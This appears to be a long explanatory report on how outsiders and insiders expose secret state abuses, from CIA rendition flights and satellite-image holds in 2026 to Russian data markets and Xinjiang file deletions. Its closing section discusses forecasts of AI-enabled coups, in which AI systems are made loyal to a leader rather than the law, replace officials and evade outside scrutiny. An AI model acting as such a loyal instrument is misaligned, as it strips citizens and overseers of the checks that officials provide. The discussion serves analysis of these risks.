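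Human Rights Watch named two of them, Poland and Romania, within days. Its flight records showed that on 22 September 2003 the aircraft N313P flew from Kabul to Szymany, a remote Polish airport near an intelligence training base. The next day it flew on to the Mihail Kogalniceanu military airfield in Romania, then to Morocco and Guantánamo. The organisation called the evidence circumstantial, according to DW's *Secret Prisons in Poland and Romania?* (2005). A staff member would not tell the Los Angeles Times (2005) how the organisation had obtained the logs, so an insider may have supplied them.

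The flight records pointed to the right countries but were misleading about the site in Romania. Human Rights Watch suspected the airfield, but the prison was in Bucharest, on the premises of a government office that handled classified information. Associated Press reporters confirmed this only in 2011, with help from former American intelligence officials. Flight records don't show where passengers were taken after landing. The Rendition Project's *The Evolution of CIA Torture*, by researchers who worked extensively with such records, warns that they are likely to mislead anyone who does not know how the programme developed.

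#### The Council of Europe's inquiry

Dick Marty, a Swiss politician, made the fullest attempt to combine the two kinds of evidence when he investigated for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. In *Secret detentions and illegal transfers of detainees*, Marty (2007) explained why Szymany hardly appeared in Europe's central flight records. The CIA's flight-planning contractor had filed dummy plans naming airports where the crews did not intend to land. Polish controllers then guided the aircraft to Szymany without a proper plan.

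Marty's team worked out the real routes from hundreds of pages of raw aviation messages, and two Polish sources supplied records of landings. At least ten flights served the prison between 2002 and 2005. One arrived from Kabul on 7 March 2003, six days after the capture of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks. But no Polish witness had seen a prisoner leave an aircraft.

Marty's team learned the rest by speaking to more than 30 current and former members of intelligence services, including contractors. They identified the training base as the prison and told him that Poland's president, Aleksander Kwasniewski, had been the main authority behind his country's part in the programme. Outsiders can try to repeat the analysis of the flights, but they have to trust Marty's account of what his anonymous sources told him.

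Governments and courts responded unevenly. In more than 18 months, Polish authorities gave Marty none of their own flight records. Poland's air navigation agency later released logs in response to a freedom of information request. The Open Society Justice Initiative described the release as the first on-the-record confirmation by a Polish agency that the aircraft had landed in Poland repeatedly. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held Poland responsible for its part in the detentions. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans over the kidnapping in Milan. Despite strong evidence from both insiders and outsiders, American courts dismissed lawsuits by Arar and el-Masri on security grounds, and nobody in the United States has faced prosecution, according to TRT World.

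### How the two kinds of source depended on each other

Anwar got his number, which Priest called "the first concrete piece of data" in the case, from an airport worker. The Swedish team got it from an aviation official, and Grey got his logs from a man with access to air traffic control records. None of these people seems to have known the CIA's secrets. They resembled the Russian police officers who looked up passenger lists in the Navalny case, except that Grey's source, at least, knew what the reporter was after.

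John Sifton, who investigated the prisons for Human Rights Watch, recalls in *Spying on the CIA* that investigators discovered many facts for themselves but found or confirmed much of the information through leaks. Some of their discoveries depended on carelessness. For instance, CIA officers phoned home from European hotels, which later helped to confirm who they were.

Outside records can also help reporters get insiders to talk. An official who will not volunteer a secret may be willing to confirm one that a reporter already has on paper. After Grey published the first flight logs, he found CIA sources who would discuss renditions on the record. *Time* suggests they may have feared being blamed while the White House denied that anyone was sending prisoners to be tortured. Marty's sources began to talk candidly after President Bush acknowledged the secret prisons in September 2006.

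Outsiders did particularly well once they had an official document to work on. In 2014, a Senate committee published a summary of its inquiry, in which the CIA had blacked out the names of the countries that hosted the agency's secret prisons. The Intercept's *Map of CIA black sites* (2014) identified most of the locations from earlier reports and detainees' statements. The Rendition Project's *CIA Torture Unredacted* (2019) used open sources to recover more of what the agency had removed. But the summary itself came from Senate investigators with access to the CIA's files.

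### How much a shrinking staff changes the odds

If each of a secret programme's *N* insiders independently has a chance *p* of leaking it, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure is about 63 per cent with 1,000 insiders and about 2 per cent with 20.

To bring the chance of exposure back to 63 per cent, an independent outside source would need a chance *q* of exposing the secret such that 1 − (1 − *q*)(0.98) = 0.63, which makes *q* about 62 per cent. This is almost the full 63 per cent because the 20 insiders together have only a 2 per cent chance of exposing the secret.

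The figures are invented, but David Robert Grimes used the same expression in a published paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He modelled how long supposed scientific conspiracies could stay secret, and found that one involving a few thousand people would fail within decades. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states that *p* covers accidents as well as deliberate leaks. Grimes left out discoveries by outsiders, noting that they would make exposure even more likely. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, because any data used to estimate it would leave out secrets that have never come out.

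The weakest assumption is that insiders decide independently whether to leak. Insiders in the same programme know the same facts and often share the same attitudes. Sifton thinks that CIA staff talked because they considered the operations foolish and criminal, and a programme that its staff approve of may have no leakers. Suppose that half of all programmes are like that, and that in the other half each insider has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking. The average chance per insider is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of exposure with 1,000 insiders falls from 63 per cent to 43 per cent. With 20 insiders it is still about 2 per cent. Cutting staff from 1,000 to 20 therefore reduces the chance of exposure by less than it would if insiders acted independently, because the chance was lower to begin with.

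Outsiders' dependence on insiders has the opposite effect. Suppose each insider also has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving a pointer, such as a registration number or confirmation of a reporter's correct guess. Outsiders then expose the secret 62 per cent of the time with at least one pointer, but only 10 per cent of the time without one. At least one of 1,000 insiders will almost always give a pointer, but the chance that any of 20 will is less than 10 per cent.

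| Sources of exposure | 1,000 insiders | 20 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks alone | 63% | 2% |
| Leaks and an outside source that succeeds 62% of the time without help | 86% | 63% |
| Leaks and an outside source that usually needs a pointer | 86% | 17% |

While there are 1,000 insiders, the last two rows look identical. Outside investigators in such a world succeed about 62 per cent of the time, but someone who predicted from that record that they could make up for the loss of the staff would be badly wrong. Every investigation described so far took place in a world with many officials, airport workers and clerks who were willing to talk, so the success of these investigations is weak evidence of what outsiders could do without such people.

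Pointers need not come from insiders. Arar supplied one as a victim, and the bystanders who filmed in Minneapolis needed none. Outside sources are least able to replace insiders when a secret has no outside witnesses and no victims who know what happened to them, as with a legal opinion or the copying of phone records.

### Whether outside sources deter abuse better

Outside sources may prevent some abuses that leakers would only have revealed. Officials can punish a leaker and so deter other staff from leaking. The CIA fired an officer as one of the sources for the *Post*'s reporting on the programme, according to Time, and politicians demanded an inquiry into who had talked to Priest. If such punishment made each of 1,000 insiders a fifth as likely to leak, the chance of exposure in the simple sum would fall from 63 per cent to 18 per cent. It would not stop a satellite from collecting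 images, or deter a hobbyist at a foreign airport's fence whom officials cannot identify.

Officials also find it harder to bargain with outsiders. They persuaded the *Post* to withhold the names of countries, but Human Rights Watch published two of them. Swire argued that as secrets come out sooner, officials should ask before starting a programme how it would look on a newspaper's front page. They have more reason to ask this when they cannot frighten or persuade the people likely to expose the programme.

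The prisoner flights give this view only limited support. Exposure can deter officials only if they foresee it, and Grey was astonished at how little the CIA had done to protect its cover. Where the agency did think about the traces it left, it disguised them with false flight plans and invented company officers. Within days of Grey's first article on the logs, the owner sold both aircraft, but the prisons stayed open.

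A leak had a faster effect a year later. When Priest's article appeared, one host country demanded the closure of its prison "within hours", according to the Senate report, as quoted in the Lincoln Daily News. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a prison is a bigger story than an aircraft and years of work on the flights had made a strong reaction more likely. Closing a prison also didn't free the people in it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that the CIA shut its site in Thailand on 4 December 2002, after news organisations learned that it was holding an important prisoner there. The next day, according to Marty's list, an aircraft that served the Polish prison landed at Szymany.

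Some outside sources can also be punished. Unlike satellites, people who supply missing records are often at risk. Grey's contact in the aviation industry had to stay anonymous, and Russian police found the officers accused of looking up Navalny's flight.

Officials may well fear outside sources more than leakers when an abuse has to happen in the open, as an air strike like the one on Minab does. Leakers are the greater threat when a decision leaves no evidence outside the room where it is made. Outsiders had nothing to photograph in the case of the Huston Plan, which President Nixon dropped partly for fear of a leak. If officials came to fear only outsiders, they would have good reason to prefer abuses that consist of paperwork and copied data.

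## How governments have closed these sources

Officials can try to keep investigators away from the traces of abuses instead of choosing abuses that leave few traces. They have done this in five main ways: pressing suppliers to withhold images, prosecuting people who trade in records, securing or destroying their own files, taking public records offline, and encouraging the public to distrust what is still published. Few of these efforts have hidden a fact permanently. More often they have delayed a disclosure or made it more expensive.

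### Shutter control and the Afghan purchase

Since 1992, every American company that photographs the Earth from space has needed a government licence. Under a licence condition called shutter control, the government can order the company to withhold images for national security reasons, though it has never formally done so. The Columbia Journalism Review explains that such an order would be largely protected from a First Amendment challenge because it would go to a satellite operator and not to a newspaper.

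In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the US government restricted satellite images by buying them up instead of issuing an order. Only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country in high resolution, so the Pentagon could shut out other customers by buying all its available time there, for about $2 million a month. Newspapers couldn't buy a picture of a bombed village, and they had no government order to challenge in court.

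A 1996 law barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel and the Palestinian territories that were sharper than those on sale from foreign companies. Regulators kept the limit at two metres until 2020, although the French company Airbus had been selling 50-centimetre images for years. By then the limit was hurting American companies' sales more than it was protecting secrets, but it also kept Google Earth's free images of Gaza blurry.

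### The withholding of images in 2026

Planet announced its first restriction on 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran: a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. A second notice lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CJR dates this notice to 11 March, but CBS News, which got the text from a Planet spokesperson, reports in *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) that customers received it on 9 March.

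On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet agreed, and applied the restriction to images taken since 9 March. According to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026), Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended, but offered to release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor said the government had not contacted it. Under its own policy, it was already limiting who could order new images of parts of the Middle East or buy old ones.

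Because the government's request was voluntary, it didn't have to meet the limits on a formal order. Under rules from 2020, such orders, known as shutter control, may cover only the "smallest area" and last only for the "shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold on the whole of Iran and the Gulf would have been hard to defend by that standard. The companies had good reason to agree, because both have large government contracts. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 per cent in 2025.

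Planet restored access in early July, after almost four months. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the release covered nearly 800 places in Iran. The images showed sunken ships and cratered runways around the port of Bushehr, and some of the craters had already been repaired. Planet's satellites had kept taking pictures throughout, so the hold only delayed this evidence. A limit on new orders does more lasting damage, because the sharp pictures it blocks are never taken and so can't be released later.

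The reopening didn't last. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). In early October the image reseller Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that the no-go zones had shrunk significantly as tensions eased. But by November access had apparently narrowed again. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that Planet was restricting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon. Two days later NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) said the limits were still in force and that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for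 a plan to regulate the whole industry.

### The security reason and the doubts about it

Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied troops and civilians. In principle they could, since a recent picture of a base shows where aircraft are parked. But as of May, CJR had found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. Several news organisations reported that Iran was getting images from China, and the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for providing them.

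Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing revelations. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Vantor's predecessor who now wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers, also doubted that the hold was meant to protect troops.

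Lair's argument is weaker for fixed targets. Troops can move within two weeks, but a radar station stays where it is, and an attacker would like to know whether last month's strike on it worked. The government could therefore reasonably want a longer hold on pictures of its own bases. A hold on pictures of Iranian towns is much harder to justify. Iran can inspect the damage there without a satellite, so withholding the images mostly hides it from everyone else. The same doubt applies to Gaza and Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, points out that the restrictions extend to these areas even though they have no official American presence.

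None of this proves that officials meant to hide wrongdoing, but the timing mattered for investigating the strike on the school in Minab. Investigators relied on images from 2 and 4 March, just before the first hold. If the April policy had applied from the first day of the war, they might have had to wait until July for Planet's pictures of the school, unless the company made an exception.

### How investigators adapted

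Reporters turned to other sellers. CJR lists companies and resellers in France, Germany, South Korea and Australia. Airbus charged a few hundred dollars for a single image. Others used the European Union's free Sentinel images, as the *New York Times* did to show how Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon.

Bellingcat's radar tool relied on the same free data. Programs of this kind collect echoes from each patch of ground on many satellite passes before and after a date, then test whether the average has changed by more than the usual variation. A common measure is

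*t* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is the average echo, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of passes, before (1) and after (2). Suppose the echo from a building averages −8 decibels over 12 passes and −10.5 over the next four, with a standard deviation of 1 both times. Then *t* is about −4.3, which chance alone would rarely produce.

But a city of 100 square kilometres contains a million ten-metre pixels, so a test that wrongly flags one undamaged pixel in a thousand would mark about 1,000 as damaged. Investigators would normally weed out these errors with high-resolution images, which the companies were withholding. Abdel-Ghani notes that without such images it is also hard to tell what kind of building stood at a site that really was damaged, or which weapon hit it.

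Planet's hold on imagery made the *Washington Post*'s count of damage at American bases less exact, but it did not keep the scale of the damage secret. As Kelevitch explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026), the reporters got around the restrictions by geolocating 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media and checking 109 of them against Sentinel-2 imagery. They published the result in May, while the hold was in force. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have let them measure the damage more precisely and with full confidence that the pictures were genuine.

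American officials also asked the European Union on 26 May to delay the release of Sentinel images, and the Council of the EU agreed on 13 July. Geoawesome reports that the delay lasts 24 hours after a satellite takes the picture and covers only an area in the Sea of Oman, and that the European Commission will keep it for as long as necessary.

A 24-hour delay in getting satellite images makes little difference to a count of damage over several months, but it matters more when investigators are checking a recent strike. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. If Sentinel-2 passes every five days and the sky is clear, the delay cuts the chance of having a picture within 72 hours of a random event from three in five to two in five, because the satellite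 has to pass within the first 48 hours. The chance of having one within 24 hours falls from one in five to zero.

### Russia's law against trading in personal data

The two police officers accused of looking up Navalny's flight already faced up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors had no equally direct law against the brokers and bot operators who resold such records. Under a new article of the criminal code, anyone who illegally obtains personal data and stores, uses or passes them on can now go to prison for up to four years. The maximum is eight years if the data cross a border, and ten if an organised group is responsible or the consequences are grave.

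Sources give different dates for the law, partly because President Putin signed it on 30 November 2024 but it took effect on 11 December. A companion law, which imposes heavy fines on companies that lose customers' data, took effect on 30 May 2025.

The best-known service to close was Eye of God, a Telegram bot that sold searches of leaked databases to anyone who paid until it shut down in 2025. Since then, brokers have reportedly moved abroad and databases have continued to leak. Russian police cannot reach brokers in other countries, but those brokers still need a clerk inside Russia to look up recent phone records. Older leaked databases can be searched without a clerk, and hackers who support Ukraine have posted many newer ones online for free.

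In Verstka's price survey, the top price for a month of someone's call logs rose fivefold between 2022 and 2025, which gives some idea of the crackdown's effect. Prosecutions had begun before the new law, so the law can explain only part of the rise. If every record had become five times as expensive, an investigation like the one into Navalny's poisoning, which might have cost a million roubles in 2020, would cost five million, or about $60,000. A large newspaper could pay that, but Grozev, who used his own money, might not have been able to.

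The law has probably protected the FSB mainly by making purchases rarer, not by stopping them. Grozev bought the same records from several dealers to catch forgeries, which a buyer who can afford only one copy can't do. Russian police officers have reportedly used the search bots themselves because they were quicker than official requests, which gives the state a reason not to end the trade completely.

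### The clean-up in Xinjiang

Better security is harder to judge than a change in prices, because governments seldom announce that they have stopped a hack. One possible example is the hacked Xinjiang Police Files, none of which is dated later than 2018. The BBC, which helped publish them, suggested that this was because the region had ordered stronger encryption in early 2019. But it is also possible that the hacker copied the files around that time and never went back.

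A broader clean-up followed later in 2019, around the time of the first big leaks. The Associated Press reported that December that officials in Xinjiang had deleted data and destroyed documents. Government workers had to clear sensitive material from their phones, computers and online storage, and delete the chat groups they used for work. Zenz had collected the QQ Files from such groups, so the order removed a way to obtain files without hacking. Officers also searched for paper records. A former detainee living abroad told the agency that eight officers had searched his ex-wife's home for his release documents.

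The clean-up did not stop the Xinjiang Police Files from being published more than two years later, because a hacker had already copied them. It seems to have worked better for later years, since the police and party documents in Zenz's list of publications all date from 2019 or earlier. Fear may have contributed as much as encryption, and officials may have written less down once the mass roundups were over.

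Deletion goes further than the other methods, because nobody can leak, steal or subpoena a file that no longer exists. But officials need records to run a detention system, and a county that burns its lists may lose track of whom it is holding and why.

### Public records that disappeared

China has also closed records it used to publish. Its courts put about 19 million documents on their public website in 2020 and about 5 million in 2023. In 2022 and 2023, foreign users lost access to the main commercial databases of Chinese company records, which researchers had used to trace who owned factories and surveillance firms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that American think-tank studies based on such open sources had helped prompt the restrictions.

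Researchers can still use saved copies of old construction tenders from Xinjiang, which remain on foreign servers, but these can't show who bought a factory last month. Researchers abroad once needed only a web browser to find such information. They may now need help from someone in China, who would risk prison. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, and detained its five Chinese employees. The same year, China widened its espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security.

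Withdrawing records has worked less well in Russia because the information is still sold on the black market. Since March 2023, the Russian property register has withheld owners' names from other people unless the owners consent. In Verstka's survey, the black-market price of that information rose by only a quarter between 2022 and 2025. Anti-corruption researchers lost a lawful source, but anyone willing to break the law could still find out who owned a property for about $30.

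### Attacks on the evidence

If the other methods fail, officials can still try to persuade people not to believe what they see. Pete Hegseth did this gently over the Minab strike. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." This is a fair objection when the question is about motives or orders, which pictures can't show, but a weak one when it is about physical damage such as craters. In a preliminary finding, the military soon reached the same conclusion as the open-source investigators, that the missile was American.

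Russia's denials over Navalny's poisoning had a better reception at home. The Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, surveyed people in December 2020, soon after Bellingcat and its partners named the FSB officers. Among those who had heard about the poisoning, 30 per cent thought it was staged, 19 per cent blamed Western intelligence services and 15 per cent thought the Russian authorities had tried to remove an opponent. The poll can't show that the denials caused these opinions, and some people may have been afraid to answer honestly by phone. But a government that controls television doesn't need to refute an investigation if it can offer viewers another story. In 2022 Russian prosecutors declared Bellingcat an "undesirable" organisation, which made it a crime for Russians to take part in its work.

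Companies can make such denials easier without meaning to. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, reports that Google paused its AI-made satellite images after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected to them. One showed fires on and around Kharg Island, near where Reuters had found a suspected oil spill in a genuine image. Someone who has seen the fake has a little more reason to doubt the genuine image.

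### When closure works

A government that wants to hide something has to stop every supplier that can show it. Suppose five companies have pictures of an event and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to withhold them, independently of the others. All five will agree only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If one of the five belongs to a hostile state and has only a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 4 per cent. Kevin O'Connell, who has run the US Office of Space Commerce, said in the NEWSru.co.il report that China can easily supply pictures of places that American companies won't show.

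The sum overstates how far friendly suppliers can be relied on, because they don't decide independently. The European Union delayed the release of its own images at Washington's request, and Gulf states that want their own satellites still depend on foreign builders and launchers, as Kelevitch shows. The sum is also based on the assumption that any supplier with a picture will publish it. Iran released images of damaged American bases because they embarrassed its enemy, but it had no reason to publish pictures of its own forces shooting protesters. Hostile states can therefore fill many of the gaps a rival leaves, but they are of little help to victims whom no rival cares about.

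Governments also have to close a source before anyone copies it. If they wait until the first scandal, they can protect only later secrets. Xinjiang's clean-up couldn't retrieve police files that had already been copied, and Russia's new law couldn't remove the old databases from other people's computers.

How long a government needs to keep a source closed depends on what its officials fear. If they only need to get through a vote or a news conference, two weeks may be enough, so Planet's delay could have been a success even though the pictures became available again. If they fear prosecution, they have to keep the evidence hidden for decades, and withholding images can't guarantee that while the images still exist.

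A closure shouldn't show people where to look. Baidu's blank tiles led Killing's team to the camps, and the missing passport entries of Russian officers made Grozev suspicious. A hold on satellite images of the whole Gulf doesn't reveal which base or village matters. But it also cuts off shipping companies, insurers and aid agencies that have done nothing wrong, and they can switch to foreign suppliers that Washington has less influence over.

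## What could still be found out about a state run by AI

A government that can't close every outside source can instead reduce the number of people who know its secrets. In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar forecast that advanced AI would let leaders replace officials with AI systems loyal only to them. If leaders replaced enough officials, the result would be an AI-run state, in which AI systems do most of the work that officials do now. The researchers worried mainly about who would hold power in such a state, but their forecast is also relevant to what outsiders could learn about it.

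### Why leaders might replace officials

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom can stall, refuse or talk to a reporter. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that leaders who want to centralise power have to offer such people a plausible justification, because these people have their own ethical standards. AI systems would carry out the same orders "with far fewer qualms".

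For the forecast to come true, AI systems would have to outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration. The three researchers thought this plausible within five or ten years, but noted broad disagreement. Governments would also have to give the systems real work, and somebody would have to make them loyal to a leader instead of the law. The researchers don't expect that loyalty to arise by default, because systems in government would face a lot of scrutiny. They think it could still happen, partly because a leader's legitimate authority makes it hard to write a rule for when a machine should disobey. There would be less time to work out such a rule during a war or a pandemic.

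In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch with only minimal checks on legality, and continues despite a media outcry and officials' resignations. People who resign in protest know a good deal and have a motive to talk, so the changeover might produce more leaks than usual. Former officials could also help hackers understand stolen files, as Belarusian police officers did. But their knowledge would go out of date, and after ten years the systems they knew might no longer exist.

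### What would disappear with the staff

Many of the outside investigations described so far relied on somebody's phone, carelessness or greed. Bellingcat could identify the men who followed Navalny because they booked flights, registered cars and once switched on the wrong phone, none of which a drone does. A police lieutenant in Samara allegedly sold passenger data that his job let him look up, but if software handled such requests, there might be no officer to bribe. County police in Xinjiang kept copies of the leaders' speeches to study, but a government can give an AI system new instructions without calling a meeting.

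Forethought adds that nobody can build an army in secret today, because the work takes many people a long time. AI could do the work faster and without those people, but it would still need a factory. A drone plant built in three months would appear in up to 90 of Planet's daily satellite pictures, though these would expose it only if the company didn't withhold them and somebody thought to look.

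AI systems also make mistakes, and a disclosure that began with one could meet even the strict standard for needing no insider, since an insider is a person. Such mistakes might be rarer than human ones but worse, because many copies of one system share the same faults. One fault in a widely used system could expose everything it handles, while a careless official exposes only a fragment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that AI is entering government and national security work faster than the institutions responsible for securing it are adapting.

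An AI system might even disclose a secret on purpose. Slavkovik and van der Torre (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, point out that machines "generate and keep secrets", and that artificial agents have already shown they can blow the whistle. They want regulators to decide what machines may report and how to protect the people who build those machines. Such disclosures could be a useful safeguard in a lawful government, but a leader who replaced officials with AI to get rid of whistleblowers would test the AI for this tendency.

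### Policies that somebody has to write down

Officials can carry out a policy that nobody has put in writing, because they take hints from their superiors and notice who gets promoted. AI systems usually need more explicit direction, either through a prompt (an instruction in ordinary language) or through training on examples of the decisions they should make. Operators also tend to log a system's inputs and outputs to find faults. An AI-run state could therefore produce a fuller written record of its policies than a human bureaucracy does.

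Part of such a record turned up on an unsecured server in China linked to the search company Baidu. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it, and the research group China Media Project (2025) analysed a small part of the data. Each article in the set came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and sort the article into one of 38 categories, for use in monitoring public opinion. The highest-priority categories were military matters, social developments and current political affairs. The only specific example given for any category was Taiwan's political situation. The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024, and one gave advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

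Global Voices puts the dataset at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. That averages more than two megabytes per item, far more than the text of a news article takes up, so the files probably hold other material too.

When China Media Project gave the instruction to Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category in a format other software can read. The instruction therefore works, but nobody has confirmed that Baidu wrote it, or established whether regulators or a company chose the categories. Companies in China also sell public-opinion monitoring. Local governments made up 57 per cent of their clients in 2013, and corporate brands buy the service too. The data are good evidence that somebody was automating work that thousands of people used to do, and weaker evidence of a government order. They don't show what happened to anyone whose writing the system flagged.

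A more careful state could use code words, or train a model on past decisions so that the policy existed only in the numbers inside the model. An investigator who obtained the model could still test it in a way that no police force would let an outsider test its officers. The investigator could invent 1,000 case files, copy each one with only the person's ethnicity changed, and compare the model's recommendations. If it recommended detention for 300 people described as Uyghur and 20 described as Han Chinese, the policy would be clear whatever the written instructions were.

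Investigators can question a publicly available AI model without having to steal it. Global Voices reports that Alex Colville of China Media Project asked two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The earlier version answered in detail. An update about four months later gave less information and defended the official position more emphatically. This was a small discovery, and China's rules openly require AI services to uphold "Socialist Core Values". But without an insider's help, the comparison revealed something about how those rules worked in practice.

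### A police user's chats with ChatGPT

AI companies can also see what their customers ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement and then banned. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included fake social media accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. The model refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish the text.

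Other status reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. The user claimed that one province had 300 operators, and mentioned more than 100 tactics in total. Operators had supposedly posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that he or she had broken the law and, in another case, forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media platform to take something down.

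OpenAI's investigators compared these claims with public posts. They found a hashtag the user had mentioned, which means roughly "right-wing symbiont", on several platforms from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The user also described using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to announce the death of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported posts like these in 2023.

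These matches make it very likely that the user knew about real operations. They can't confirm the parts that happened offline, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could neither prove nor disprove all the claims. People who write status reports also have reason to flatter their own unit, though this user did not always do so. One update recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts had drawn over 300 shares or comments. Readers can check many of the public posts themselves, but they have to take OpenAI's word for what was in the chats, and OpenAI competes with the Chinese companies whose models the user mentioned.

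If the user was a police officer or contractor, the disclosure came from an insider's careless mistake, so it meets the looser standard but not the strict one. OpenAI's model declined to plan the campaign, but the police seem to have gone ahead without it. An AI system that refuses an order can restrain a leader only if no other system or person will carry it out.

A state that used only models it ran itself would have avoided this exposure. The user's reports mentioned trials of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can host such models privately and send no data to the developer. The police exposed themselves mostly through paperwork, which they needed because hundreds of people worked on the operations. An automated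 campaign could keep its records on the state's own machines.

When a government buys AI from a private company, the company's engineers who are allowed to read the system's logs are insiders and could leak what they see. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who argues that whistleblowers need more legal protection as governments rely more on private parties. But there is little precedent for relying on a supplier's staff to expose wrongdoing by its customer. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation that had done wrong. Forethought also expects AI companies to replace many of their own employees with AI. It recommends that these companies log how people use their systems and review the logs for signs of misuse, but a leader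 who controlled the company could stop the review.

### Reading a large archive with AI

AI also helps outsiders read the documents that do get out. Researchers spent nine months on the Geedge files. Keyword searches mostly turn up what reporters already suspect. A language model can read every document and answer a question about each one, such as whether it describes a person held without charge. This works even if the document uses a euphemism that no reporter would have searched for. The model can also link a nickname in one file to an ID number in another that probably belongs to the same person.

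Using AI to read a large archive is now cheap. In AISI's tests, it cost about $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to process 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, in one run. An archive of 100,000 documents averaging 1,000 words has roughly 130 million tokens. New documents may cost more per token than AISI's runs did, because companies often charge less for text that a model reads repeatedly. Even at ten times AISI's price, reading the whole archive once would cost about $600.

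Accuracy is a bigger problem than price. If 60 emails in an archive of six million describe unlawful detentions, a model that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would return 54 real finds and about 6,000 false ones. A second, closer reading that keeps 90 per cent of the real finds and 5 per cent of the false ones would leave about 49 real and 300 false. A reporter could read those 350 or so emails in a few days, but 11 of the 60 would be missing. The reporter would still have to authenticate the 49, which AI-made forgeries have made harder.

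Governments can use the same tools on their own files. An agency could use a model to find every document that would embarrass it, then delete them or lock them away before hackers could get them. It could also study satellite pictures and flight records to learn what an outsider would notice.

### Whether hackers could still get in

A hacked archive might be the only way for outsiders to learn why an AI-run state acted as it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, partly because intruders can use the same tools that defenders use to find flaws.

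Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it restricted the model to a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could secure their products, and in June it admitted about 150 more. Anthropic's rules exclude companies controlled from China or Russia. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho reviewed the early public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

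Later data suggest that the model helped find them too. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared firms that had access with Chinese technology firms that did not. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. This is roughly what would happen if attackers carried on as before while firms disclosed more flaws. So the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, but it is less clear that attackers did any worse. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the fixes.

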